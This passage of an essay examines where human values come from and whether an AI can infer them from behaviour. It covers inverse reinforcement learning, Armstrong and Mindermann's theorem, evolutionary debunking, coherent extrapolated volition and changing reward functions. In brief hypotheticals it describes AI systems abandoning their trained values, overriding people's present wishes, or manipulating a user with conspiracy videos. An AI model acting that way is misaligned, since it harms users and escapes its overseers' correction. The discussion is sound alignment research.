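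Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) looked for shared moral rules in anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. They chose seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They found 962 passages in which people judged one of these good or bad, and in 961 of them people judged it good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of the owner.

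This is strong evidence that people widely approve of cooperation, but weaker evidence that morality consists of cooperation, because the researchers searched only for these seven behaviours, not for everything each society considered moral. They also did not find all seven in every society. Outsiders wrote most of the descriptions, and they may have noticed mainly the rules they recognized from home. Even if every society had a rule about helping one's group, societies could still differ about who belongs to the group.

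### How much do countries differ?

For the Global Preferences Survey, Armin Falk and colleagues questioned 80,000 people in 76 countries in 2012 about patience, risk, trust, altruism, returning favours and punishing unfairness. Differences between countries accounted for only about 7% to 14% of the variation between people, depending on the preference. Two people from the same country therefore differ almost as much, on average, as two people picked from anywhere in the survey.

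But part of the variation within countries is measurement error. If half the variation in the answers about altruism were error, country would account for about 24% of the real differences instead of 12%. The researchers also chose the questions that best predicted the choices students in Germany made with real money, and those questions may work less well in a village in Malawi.

Countries differ far more on some other questions. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2019 whether society should accept homosexuality, 94% of Swedes said yes, compared with 7% of Nigerians.

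Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analysed 406,185 answers to the World Values Survey from 76 countries and found that values diverged between countries from 1981 to 2022. The differences grew most on questions of tolerance and self-expression, such as whether divorce is ever acceptable and whether children should learn obedience. Rich Western countries moved away from the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike.

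The early surveys covered few countries, most of them rich, so there is little evidence of what values people in poorer countries started with. People in some countries may also have become more willing to tell interviewers what they think, and people in others less willing, which would look like a change in values. But changes in candour alone are unlikely to explain a shift as large as the one in the West.

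### Which accounts do the findings fit?

| Finding | Supports | Fails to separate | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twins have more similar values than fraternal twins | Genes as a source of differences | Genes that encode a value from genes that affect temperament, reward or learning | Upbringing as the only source of differences |
| Growing up in the same home has little effect on most adult values | Lifelong learning, with people seeking out what suits them | Genes from the culture that a whole country shares | Parents as the main source of lasting differences |
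| Much of the variation is unshared | Individual experience and chance | Experience, chance and measurement error | Genes as a complete explanation |
| Schwartz's circle and ranking recur across countries | A shared human nature | Inherited values from solutions that every society needs | Values as mostly luck |
| People in 60 societies approve of cooperation | Evolved concern for others | Natural selection from cultural learning | Moral rules as arbitrary customs |
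| Most variation in economic preferences lies within countries | Genes, experience and chance | These three from one another | National culture as the main source |
| Values have diverged since 1981 | Culture and changing circumstances | Wealth, religion and politics | Genetic change as the cause |

The last row is compatible with the first. The biologist Richard Lewontin imagined scattering seeds from one bag over a rich field and a poor one. Within each field the soil is uniform, so the plants differ in height only because of their genes, but the average difference between the fields is due entirely to the soil. In the same way, genes could explain much of the variation in tolerance among Swedes today even if they played no part in making Swedes more tolerant than their grandparents were.

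## Can an AI infer values from behaviour without a theory of where they come from?

A person's behaviour depends on what she wants, what she believes and how well she plans. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumed she was good at getting what she wanted would conclude that she wanted to be tired and late. An AI that attributed her behaviour to a weakness for immediate pleasures might decide that she enjoys writing through the night, and might then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

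Most people would say she misjudged how long the work would take. They make such corrections constantly, usually without noticing. An AI would need a rule for making them, and it may not be able to find one by watching people.

### The noisy-choice model

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour often assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip. In the standard model, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability that someone picks an option is proportional to

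*e*^(β × reward)

Here β is a rationality parameter. At 0 the person chooses at random, and at a high positive value she almost always takes the best option. If it is negative, she tends to take the worse one. With two options, only the gap between their rewards matters:

β × (reward of cake − reward of fruit) = ln(chance of cake ÷ chance of fruit)

Suppose a woman picks cake over fruit 70% of the time. The right-hand side is then ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. An AI can work out the product of β and the gap from her choices, but not β or the gap separately.

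| Rationality parameter | Reward gap (cake minus fruit) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | She prefers cake a little and chooses fairly reliably |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | She prefers cake a lot but chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −0.85 | She prefers fruit and tends to choose against her own preference |

All three rows predict the same lunches, however long the AI watches her.

Mistaking a parameter of 1 for 0.1 does little harm in a case like this. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that if people really choose in this noisy way, a learner with the wrong positive parameter will still rank every course of action correctly. The mistake only multiplies all the rewards by the same number, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out.

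It does more harm if the parameter changes during the day. With a gap of 0.85, the woman chooses cake 70% of the time when her parameter is 1, but only 52% of the time when she is tired in the evening and it falls to 0.1. An AI that assumed a fixed parameter would think she liked cake less in the evening. The scale also matters if there is one slice left and the AI has to decide which of two people wants it more.

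Getting the sign wrong is much worse, because the AI would then take away the cake she wants.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this principle does not rule out the possibility that a woman keeps choosing against her own wishes, even though that explanation sounds needlessly complicated.

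"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" explains a person's behaviour with a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into actions. The planner contains all her skill, mistakes and biases. The paper supposes that the AI already knows what she would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her. Even then, the AI can't rule out any reward function, because some planner would turn it into exactly what she does.

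Three absurd explanations always fit:

- She wants nothing. Her planner produces the same actions whatever the reward function is.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she fails every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Suppose the shortest description of everything the woman would do takes 1,000,000 bits. Any correct explanation yields that description when its planner is applied to its reward function. If that step takes 100 bits, any correct explanation must be at least 999,900 bits long. Otherwise, the explanation and the step together would describe her behaviour in fewer than 1,000,000 bits.

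The absurd explanations are almost that short. A program for the one in which she is perfectly rational contains the description of her behaviour plus an instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. If that instruction takes another 100 bits, the total is 1,000,100 bits, which is at most 200 bits longer than the best possible explanation.

A sensible explanation might be that she likes cake, worries about her health and gives in when she is tired. Armstrong and Mindermann think this explanation would be considerably longer, because it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each one is. They mention experiments in which people's social security numbers affected what they would pay. A full explanation would have to include why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also depend on whose idea of a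 mistake it used. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

This part is a conjecture, and the whole result depends on using a programming language in which the conversions are short. But reversed explanations are a problem even without the conjecture. To reverse the sensible explanation, we put a minus sign in front of every reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of what the reward function favours. The behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether a woman wants cake or wants to avoid it.

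Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. Without any, the AI could do great harm. Whatever it did, some reward function that fits the woman's behaviour would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

### Is there a way round the theorem?

One critic argued that favouring simple explanations could still pick out the right one. The woman's behaviour comes from her brain, and if her brain contains a planner and a reward function, the shortest description of her behaviour probably includes both. A search for short explanations would then find that description before the absurd ones. Another reader doubted that anyone's brain contains a reward function that drives everything they do. Even if it did, the reversed explanation would be about as short as the true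 one.

The critic replied that if this were a real problem, simplicity would be useless in every science, because anyone can add two cancelling minus signs to a physics theory. That is true, but it does no harm in physics, because both versions make the same predictions, and predictions are what people mostly want from the theory. An AI meant to bring the woman what she likes has to get the sign of her preferences right. *preferences as an instinctive stance* draws the same distinction between attributing preferences to people in order to predict their behaviour and doing so in order to satisfy those preferences.

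The theorem also applies if the AI asks the woman what she wants, because her answer is another piece of behaviour. To interpret it, the AI must assume that she is honest and knows what she wants.

These assumptions are reasonable in most conversations, and much of the disagreement is about how much designers can reasonably assume. Hardly anyone thinks people are trying to avoid the lunches they choose. People also agree surprisingly often about what others want and when they are being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that humans share some normative assumptions. An AI could learn these assumptions from people's judgments of many examples like the late paper. It would then know what people regard as a mistake, but its designers would be assuming that people are mostly right. That assumption seems safe for the student's deadline but much less safe for someone who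 gives all her money to a church.

### Evidence from inside the mind

An AI might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and in this hand two exactly opposite motives could explain why. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by losing.

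If the AI could read the procedure in Alice's head, it could see whether she had estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she thought those chances were good or because she thought they were bad. But it would have to know which parts of her brain represent cards, Bob and winning, and neurons don't have helpful names as the variables in a computer program might. Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a way to turn a snapshot of the brain into a list of beliefs, preferences and biases.

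A theory of how values form could supply part of what is missing. If Byrnes is right about the brain's innate drives, for example, researchers would know where to look for signals that a person finds something good or bad.

### Learning people's mistakes along with their values

Shah and colleagues tested whether an AI could learn how people plan, instead of relying on a model its designers chose in advance. They simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some simulated people planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious, or liable to give in to a small reward on the way to a large one. Each type also had a version that chose partly at random. The researchers scored the rewards the AI inferred by calculating how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect if it used them to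 plan.

An AI that assumed that people plan perfectly got 67% on average, and one that assumed that they choose noisily got 80%. When the AI could first study 7,000 examples with known rewards, it got 90%. Without any known rewards, it got 86% if it began by assuming that people plan almost perfectly and then adjusted both the planner and the rewards to fit. It got less than 3% without that starting assumption.

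The failed version was better at predicting behaviour. For simulated people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of their moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-perfect planning. Yet it collected only 2.6% of the available reward, compared with 88.5% for the other version. This is a small, measurable example of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

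Shah and colleagues were not very encouraged by their successes, because the neural network they used to represent planning was only approximate. The approximation lost more reward than learning the biases gained. When the AI learned from watching perfect planners, it collected 98% of the reward using an exact model of their planning, compared with about 87% using the neural network.

That technical problem now looks much less serious. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. On Shah and colleagues' test, the network came close to the best possible score. The method also worked for simulated robot arms, even with very bad demonstrations, as long as they contained some information about the goal. It could in principle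 learn from gestures too. A model that assumes noisy but competent action would misinterpret someone pointing at a cup, because she isn't trying to get it by pointing.

The network replaces the assumption that people are rational with the assumption that the people it is later used on behave like those in its training examples. Someone also has to supply the correct rewards for those examples. Supplying them is easy if the task is to move a block, because the experimenter decides where the block should go. But no experimenter can assign a woman a certain degree of love for her children and then record how she acts on it. People would have to label examples of values like that with their own judgments about what somebody really wanted, and those judgments would include the normative assumptions.

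### How much damage does a wrong model do?

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some extent. This might not matter much if small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred values.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, a tiny error in an AI's model of their behaviour can lead to a huge error in the reward it infers. But the proof relies on a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model at precisely the actions the AI happened to observe. The paper also proves that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model under a further condition, which roughly means that choices respond steadily to rewards. For instance, if a woman already prefers chocolate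 to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead her to switch to vanilla.

They also tested ten people on a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, the AI got steadily better at inferring where the players were trying to land.

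Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, think Hong and colleagues were wrong to count two reward functions as close if their numbers were close. A reward gap of 0.01 in favour of cake is numerically close to a gap of 0.01 in favour of fruit, but the two lead to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate instead compare how reward functions rank courses of action. By that measure, even a tiny error about how much a person discounts the future can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one.

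For example, a reward function might give a reward of 900,000 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000,000 for leaving it one step later. If a person values a reward at the next step at 0.90 of the same reward now (a discount factor of 0.90), the penalty amounts to 900,000 when she enters, and the two cancel out. An AI that assumes this discount factor therefore cannot tell from her choices whether her reward function includes the reward and penalty. If it wrongly infers that they are included and her real discount factor is 0.91, the penalty amounts to 910,000. Entering the room would then be a net loss of 10,000 under the inferred function, which could easily outweigh everything she cares about. A mistake about how actions change the world can have similar effects.

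An AI with a wrong model of a person's behaviour would get no warning of the error. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, a wrong model still produces a definite reward function, which may not be the person's own.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Skalse and Abate ask what an AI could guarantee if people might have any reward function, while Hong and colleagues' more hopeful findings concern fairly ordinary mistakes. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions might remove the worst cases, provided the true one is not ruled out. A theory of where values come from could help decide which to rule out, since no plausible history of natural selection or learning would give a woman a reward of 900,000 for walking into a room.

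Knowledge of people's biases can even make it easier to infer their values. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone near a dangerous hole with prizes beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't show which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize she likes more, but an observer can learn from this only if he knows she is an optimist.

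### What each account would add

Suppose the AI now also knows how the woman came to choose cake 70% of the time.

According to the evolutionary account, sugar was scarce for most of her ancestors, so she inherited a strong attraction to sweet food. The AI might therefore expect her to eat more cake than she would choose on reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a more general form of this idea, which is to assume that human biases were sensible in ancestral environments and to work out from those environments how people plan. They think this would be extremely difficult, and they firmly reject the assumption it requires, that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Sarma and Hay propose a more modest approach, which uses the emotional systems that mammals share as a first guess about what people want.

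Evolution does not rule out the reversed explanation either. An animal that acted against normal drives would starve, but one whose drives were also reversed would eat exactly what a normal animal eats, and natural selection depends on what animals eat, not on how an observer describes their motives. The scarcity of sugar does not settle whether her appetite is a mistake, because the AI can call it one only by assuming that her reflective judgment counts for more than her appetite.

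Under the experiential account, the AI would look at her past rewards and the situations in which she got them. Suppose she ate cake mainly at birthday parties as a child, and now chooses it 90% of the time in company and 50% of the time alone. If half her lunches are in company, she chooses it 70% of the time overall. But β times the reward gap is about 2.2 in company and 0 alone, so the figure of 0.85 describes neither situation. An AI that took the situation into account would bring cake to a party but would have no reason to leave it on her desk.

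Her history would also show what she has had a chance to learn. If the fruit is mango and she has never tried one, her choices so far reflect a guess about mangoes. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning which option is best. In a simulation with four options and 2,000 rounds, a wrong assumption about the learner's initial beliefs caused the largest errors early on, and these generally shrank with more observations. A wrong assumption about how beliefs turn into choices also caused errors. The simulated observer knew the exact probability of every choice, which nobody would know about a real person.

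Past rewards can also explain avoidance. Sotala describes how someone afraid of snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, and then become anxious about any situation in which a friend might suggest one. An AI that observed only the refusals might infer that the person disliked their friends.

But a complete history would still leave some questions open. Suppose advertising had raised her cake-eating from 50% to 70%. The AI could conclude that she now likes cake more, or that she likes it as much as before and the adverts are making her act against her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both kinds of explanation can fit everything a manipulated person does. Even a brain scan might not show which is right. If eating cake sets off a signal that makes her more likely to choose cake again, then cake is rewarding by definition, but by the same definition cigarettes are rewarding to a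 smoker.

Under the developmental account, the AI would look at her household. Perhaps her grandmother bakes the cake and is hurt when anyone refuses it. The woman's real options are then to eat cake or to upset her grandmother, so her choice reveals little about her taste. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues on learners that are wrong about which options a person had, and this error is sometimes catastrophic. Knowing the household's customs would prevent it in this case, but would help less if she had come to believe that refusing homemade food is wrong wherever she is. The AI would then have to decide whether this is one of her values or a habit that stops her from getting what she wants.

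Finally, her preference could be an accident. On her first day in the canteen, the cake may have been nearer the till, and she has bought it ever since. The AI could test this by suggesting that the canteen swap the two trays for a month. If she takes the fruit just as happily, her preference was weak, and the AI would waste its time going to great lengths to find her cake. If she walks round to the cake, she has probably come to like it, however the habit began.

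In all these cases, knowing where the preference came from helps most with factual questions, such as what she believed, what her options were and what she would do in a new situation. An AI with enough varied observations might answer many of these questions without a theory of origins, though perhaps much more slowly. With either method, somebody still has to decide which of her impulses count as mistakes, and that decision is partly about which of a person's values deserve to be followed.

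### Are there stable values to infer?

Alexey Turchin, who writes about AI safety, thinks the search for human values may be misguided because they are descriptions that people find useful, not separate objects in the brain. He also thinks they don't predict behaviour very well. Someone offered tea or coffee may have no preference until she hears the question. She then imagines, say, a large coffee and a small tea, and chooses between those. If the question had been worded differently, she might have imagined something else and chosen the other drink.

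Turchin also warns that an AI will find whatever its designers' theory leads it to look for. One theory might divide the mind into conscious and unconscious parts, and another into Freud's id, ego and superego. An AI could use either to produce a tidy list of the same woman's values, and the lists might differ. A theory's consistency does not show that its list is right. This applies to every account of where values come from, including those that would help in the cake example.

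One reply is that the person choosing a drink already has tastes, and views about how she would like to make such choices, so her answer is not completely made up. Another is that AI does not need a full list of human values. Almost everybody, in almost all circumstances, wants to avoid injury and doesn't want the people they love to die. An AI that learned only this would be a good deal safer than one that had learned nothing. Turchin answered that it would be hard to make such a list both complete and safe.

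His objection is most convincing for weak preferences, which small accidents can change. If the woman would be equally happy with cake or fruit, the AI may have nothing further to discover. The objection is much less convincing for pain or love of one's children, which hardly depend on how anyone asks the question.

Turchin would prefer an AI that follows human laws and norms and does what people tell it. He wants it to bring him tea without killing his cat, and does not see why it should need to know everything else he values. Such an AI would avoid many of the difficulties of inferring values from choices. But nobody can list in advance everything it should leave alone while fetching the tea, so it would still have to work out what else he would mind.

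## Which values should an AI follow, given how people came to have them?

An AI that knew everything a woman values would still have to decide which of her values to act on. She might run to save a toddler from traffic and also feel uneasy when a foreign family moves in next door. Natural selection could have produced both reactions, but most people would want the AI to act on the first and ignore the second. If the reason to ignore her unease is that she feels it only because distrust of outsiders once helped her ancestors leave descendants, the same reasoning might count against her concern for the toddler.

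### Can a value's origin discredit it?

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that somebody gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief could still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there. But she would have believed it whether or not it was true, so she no longer has a good reason to believe it.

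An evolutionary debunking argument treats natural selection as the pill. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. (Philosophers call this view moral realism.)
2. Evolution has influenced our moral beliefs.
3. Evolution favours beliefs that help people leave descendants, whether or not they are true.
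4. The beliefs that help people leave descendants are not the same as the moral truths.
5. So we have good reason to think that our moral beliefs are mistaken.

The best-known version is in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). People almost everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour is a reason to do one in return, while hardly anyone thinks it is a reason to do harm. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel called upon to kill other men's babies, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street thinks selection produced tendencies simpler than these judgments, such as an urge to protect one's young, and that these tendencies influenced what people came to judge right. She doesn't think genes encode the judgments themselves.

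Realists then have to explain how selection is related to the moral truth, which leads to Street's dilemma:

1. If the two are unrelated, people could have reached the moral truth only by extraordinary luck, like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides choose their course.
2. If selection did lead people to the truth, then seeing moral truths must have helped our ancestors reproduce. But there is a simpler explanation. Parents who feel they must protect their babies have more surviving children, whether or not the feeling is correct.
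3. So realists must either accept that most moral judgments are probably wrong or rely on a poor scientific explanation.

People have argued themselves out of many inherited attitudes, so reflection seems able to correct values that evolution distorted. Street replies that people can only test some of their values against others, which won't help if evolution distorted all of them. McKay (2023) also denies, in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, that moral reflection is independent of evolution.

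Street's own solution is to give up realism. If what is good for a person depends on which of their values would survive comparison with all the rest, it doesn't matter that evolution supplied many of those values. The person can still be wrong, for example if they think outsiders deserve less but would drop that view after comparing it with their other values.

Street points out that any strong influence on people's values, not just evolution, creates the same problem for realists. A Hindu in Bhubaneswar who thinks a widow shouldn't eat fish would probably think otherwise if she had grown up in Philadelphia. Participants who defended a survey answer they never gave had an even worse source for their opinion. So realists can't avoid the debunking argument by showing that values come mostly from culture, reward or luck rather than evolution.

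### Replies to the debunking argument

The philosopher Thomas Nagel rejects the evolutionary explanation of moral judgment because he is surer that moral realism is true. Vavova compares this to ignoring an optician. If tests suggest that a man is colour-blind, he can't answer them by pointing at a wall and insisting that it looks green. Ronald Dworkin's reply, that people may have been lucky, has the same weakness.

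David Enoch's reply is more promising. He argues that if survival is generally good, then selection led people towards a moral truth by making them want to survive, even though moral truth played no part in selection. Erik Wielenberg similarly argues that any creature clever enough to believe it has rights does have them. Both replies start from a moral belief, which is the kind of belief the debunker has told us to doubt.

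Vavova answers that the debunker needs moral beliefs too. The fourth step of the argument, that morality differs from whatever helps people reproduce, seems obvious only because we already think morality is about more than having children. If we aren't allowed to assume anything about morality, we can't tell whether evolution led us towards it or away from it.

For this reason, I think it would be hard to debunk every value at once, but Vavova's answer does not rule out narrower arguments. The woman can doubt her unease about the neighbours because it has a plausible evolutionary explanation and conflicts with her belief in fairness. Her concern for the toddler also has an evolutionary explanation, but it fits with almost everything else she values. The origin of a value is therefore a reason to re-examine it, and we have to rely on other values to do so.

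### What debunking could do to an AI

Dale and Saad argue that AI developers need to take debunking arguments seriously even if the arguments are unsound. An AI meant to follow human preferences will have to change its behaviour if people hear such an argument and change their minds. If the AI combines many people's preferences, the argument could also affect whose preferences count. For example, people might exclude the preferences of digital minds because of a bias that evolved when only living things could help them, and learning this would weaken the case for the exclusion.

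A capable AI could also meet a debunking argument after training and drop the values its developers gave it. Dale and Saad think this is a problem for several ways of training an AI:

- An AI that imitates people would need good examples to copy, but philosophers respond to these arguments in conflicting and often vague ways.
- An AI that infers values from behaviour has the same shortage of examples, and could abandon even correctly inferred values later.
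- With RLHF, the AI would learn from raters, and few people would trust an ordinary adult's first reaction to a debunking argument with anything important.
- Some developers hope to split hard problems among many copies of a model. This works badly when the parts depend on each other, as they do in philosophy.

Hiding debunking arguments from an AI would probably fail, because their premises are scattered throughout human writing. The AI might conclude that people had hidden an argument because it was a good one. Training it to accept some of these arguments is risky too. If it learned to reject prejudice because prejudice comes from tribal instincts, it might reject loyalty to friends and family for the same reason.

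Dale and Saad would prefer an AI that changes its values too little to one that changes them too much, because people can correct the first kind later, whereas too much change could make a safe system dangerous. They suggest a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which acts only when most or all of its members agree. As a test, developers could give three models fabricated evidence that discredits the origin of the belief that early death is bad. The models would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against would stop them. The design assumes that doing nothing is fairly safe, so it would work badly for a car on a motorway.

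### Dearnaley's proposal

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, wants to avoid most of this philosophy. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley proposes telling an AI that "human values" means the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have, including a liking for flowers and mild weather as well as moral intuitions about fairness. The AI would then have to research what those preferences are. Dearnaley admits that many current hypotheses in evolutionary psychology are only plausible stories, but thinks biologists and AIs are more likely to finish that research than philosophers are to settle ethics.

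On this proposal, shared human intuitions provide only a partial ordering, meaning that they rank some pairs of outcomes but not others. Suppose an AI is comparing ten possible futures, one of which is human extinction, and people share only the intuition that extinction is the worst. Of the 3,628,800 ways to rank ten futures from best to worst, 362,880 put extinction last. The shared intuition therefore rules out nine in ten rankings, including all the most alarming ones, but people can still disagree about which of the remaining rankings is right.

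Dearnaley also uses evolutionary mismatch, the gap between the conditions humans evolved in and those they live in now, to explain when people's values are mistaken. A love of sugar was useful on the savannah, but now it contributes to diabetes. An AI could respect the craving, follow the tastes people would have if they had evolved with today's food supply, or invent a better weight-loss drug. Dearnaley accepts that evolutionary psychology can't determine which of these an AI should do.

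Mismatch alone isn't enough to make a desire a mistake, though. Contraception is a much clearer case of evolved desires failing to produce descendants, yet few people would want an AI to correct it. People call the craving for sugar a mistake because they also want to be healthy. They are judging one value by another, as Street says they must.

A reader commenting on the post also objected that people evolved to seek power and favour their own tribe, so an AI that copied human values could be dangerous. Concern for everyone is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley replied that in a world of nuclear weapons and eight billion people, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. That may be good advice, but it comes from thinking about modern conditions, not from the evolved intuition.

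The same reader objected that people's values conflict, and that people often split about evenly on political questions. Dearnaley answered that the definition covers only what the great majority share. The definition would therefore offer little help with most of the disputes that an AI adviser to a government would face. Dearnaley also left open what to do if a few per cent of people turned out to lack the shared values for genetic reasons.

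Another reader thought the proposal still needed a way to extend old values to new situations. Dearnaley agreed, and conceded that it was an oversimplification to call the proposal an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. The AI would act only where those wishes agreed.

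Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense he wants box B, and a helpful AI that knew where the diamond was would give him that box. The harder cases involve changes in the man himself, such as if he had thought for another thousand years and might no longer want diamonds.

Yudkowsky therefore names three warning signs. "Spread" means the prediction could come out in many different ways, "muddle" means the person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" means the person would struggle to understand or accept the result. He says the AI should act where many people strongly agree and there is little spread or muddle. Yudkowsky expected to revise the text within weeks. He later noted that this had taken two days, but still thought the text was not far off.

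The proposal risks letting the AI override what people want now in the name of what they would want later. Yudkowsky felt this danger too, and wrote in a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, that his most painful memories were of people acting on his behalf because they thought they knew better.

### Would people's values converge?

CEV gives an AI much to do only if people's wishes become more alike as they learn and think. The evolutionary account offers the most hope that they will. If nearly everyone has the same basic emotions and ways of reasoning, many disagreements could come from different beliefs about the facts. Two people who both want fewer children to go hungry might stop arguing about a tax once they knew what it would do.

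The other accounts give less reason for hope. On the experiential account, people reflect using values they formed from their own rewards, so a soldier and a nurse might reach different conclusions. On the developmental account, their conclusions depend heavily on whom they learn from. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid. If the hunter-gatherer learned everything the scientist knows, he might come to care about the puzzle too. But it is unclear whether the AI would then have discovered what he wanted or given him a different life.

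Chance can affect which principles even a single person ends up with. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave people moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five, in different orders. The order affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. If the order of a few minutes' thinking can change someone's principles, a thousand years of thinking might lead them to almost any principles, depending on the order.

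Giving people longer to grow up together would not necessarily solve this. In the music experiment, each of the eight worlds settled on different hits. Similarly, if an AI predicted what people would want after talking to each other for centuries, it might predict one agreement the first time and a different one the next. The AI could guard against this by running the prediction many times with slightly different starting conditions and acting only on wishes that kept recurring. A dislike of pain would almost certainly recur, but a particular view of how much a dog's life is worth might not.

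### Do small differences matter?

Yudkowsky has long argued that a powerful enough AI with slightly wrong values could create a nearly worthless future. In his 2024 essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why the same wouldn't be true of other people, since human values also differ slightly. If small differences become enormous when someone pursues a goal to the extreme, then each of us should also fear a future designed by another person.

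Whether they become enormous depends on the values. Suppose Ann and Ben can fill 100 units of land with cities or wilderness. Ann gives cities a weight of 0.6 and wilderness 0.4, and Ben does the reverse. If every unit is worth as much as the last, Ann will build cities everywhere. Ben scores that world at 0.4 × 100 = 40, but he would score a world of only wilderness at 60, so he loses a third of what he could have had.

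Now suppose each further unit of the same thing adds less value, so that value grows with the square root of the area. Ann will choose about 69 units of city and 31 of wilderness, and Ben will choose the opposite. Ann's world now gives Ben about 92% of the value his own would. Most people get tired of having more of the same thing, so this version may be closer to ordinary human values.

But some disagreements are worse than either case. Suppose Ann thinks that computer simulations of happy people are conscious, and Ben thinks they feel nothing. Ann's ideal future might consist almost entirely of simulations, which would make it worthless to Ben. They could agree about every choice they face today and discover their disagreement only when somebody had the power to build such a world. Carlsmith's argument therefore gives people a reason to share power, even if they trust each other's present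 behaviour.

### When a person's values change

A person's earlier and later wishes may also conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger.

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every step with one fixed reward function. To cover cases like Alice's, Carroll and colleagues let the person change. They use θ for everything about her that affects how she judges things, including her beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change both the situation and θ. To score a plan, the AI adds up the rewards as usual, but somebody has to decide which θ's reward function to use at each step.

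One of their examples involves Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy videos. Suppose it has two days. At first, Bob rates a day of videos at −100. After a day of watching them he becomes a believer and rates a day of videos at +100. A day without videos is worth 0 to him either way, and turns him back into his old self. The AI has four possible plans:

| Plan | Scored by Bob as he was at the start | Scored by Bob as he is each day | Scored by Bob as he is at the end |
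|---|---|---|---|
| No videos | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Videos on day 1 only | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Videos on day 2 only | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| Videos on both days | −200 | 0 | +200 |

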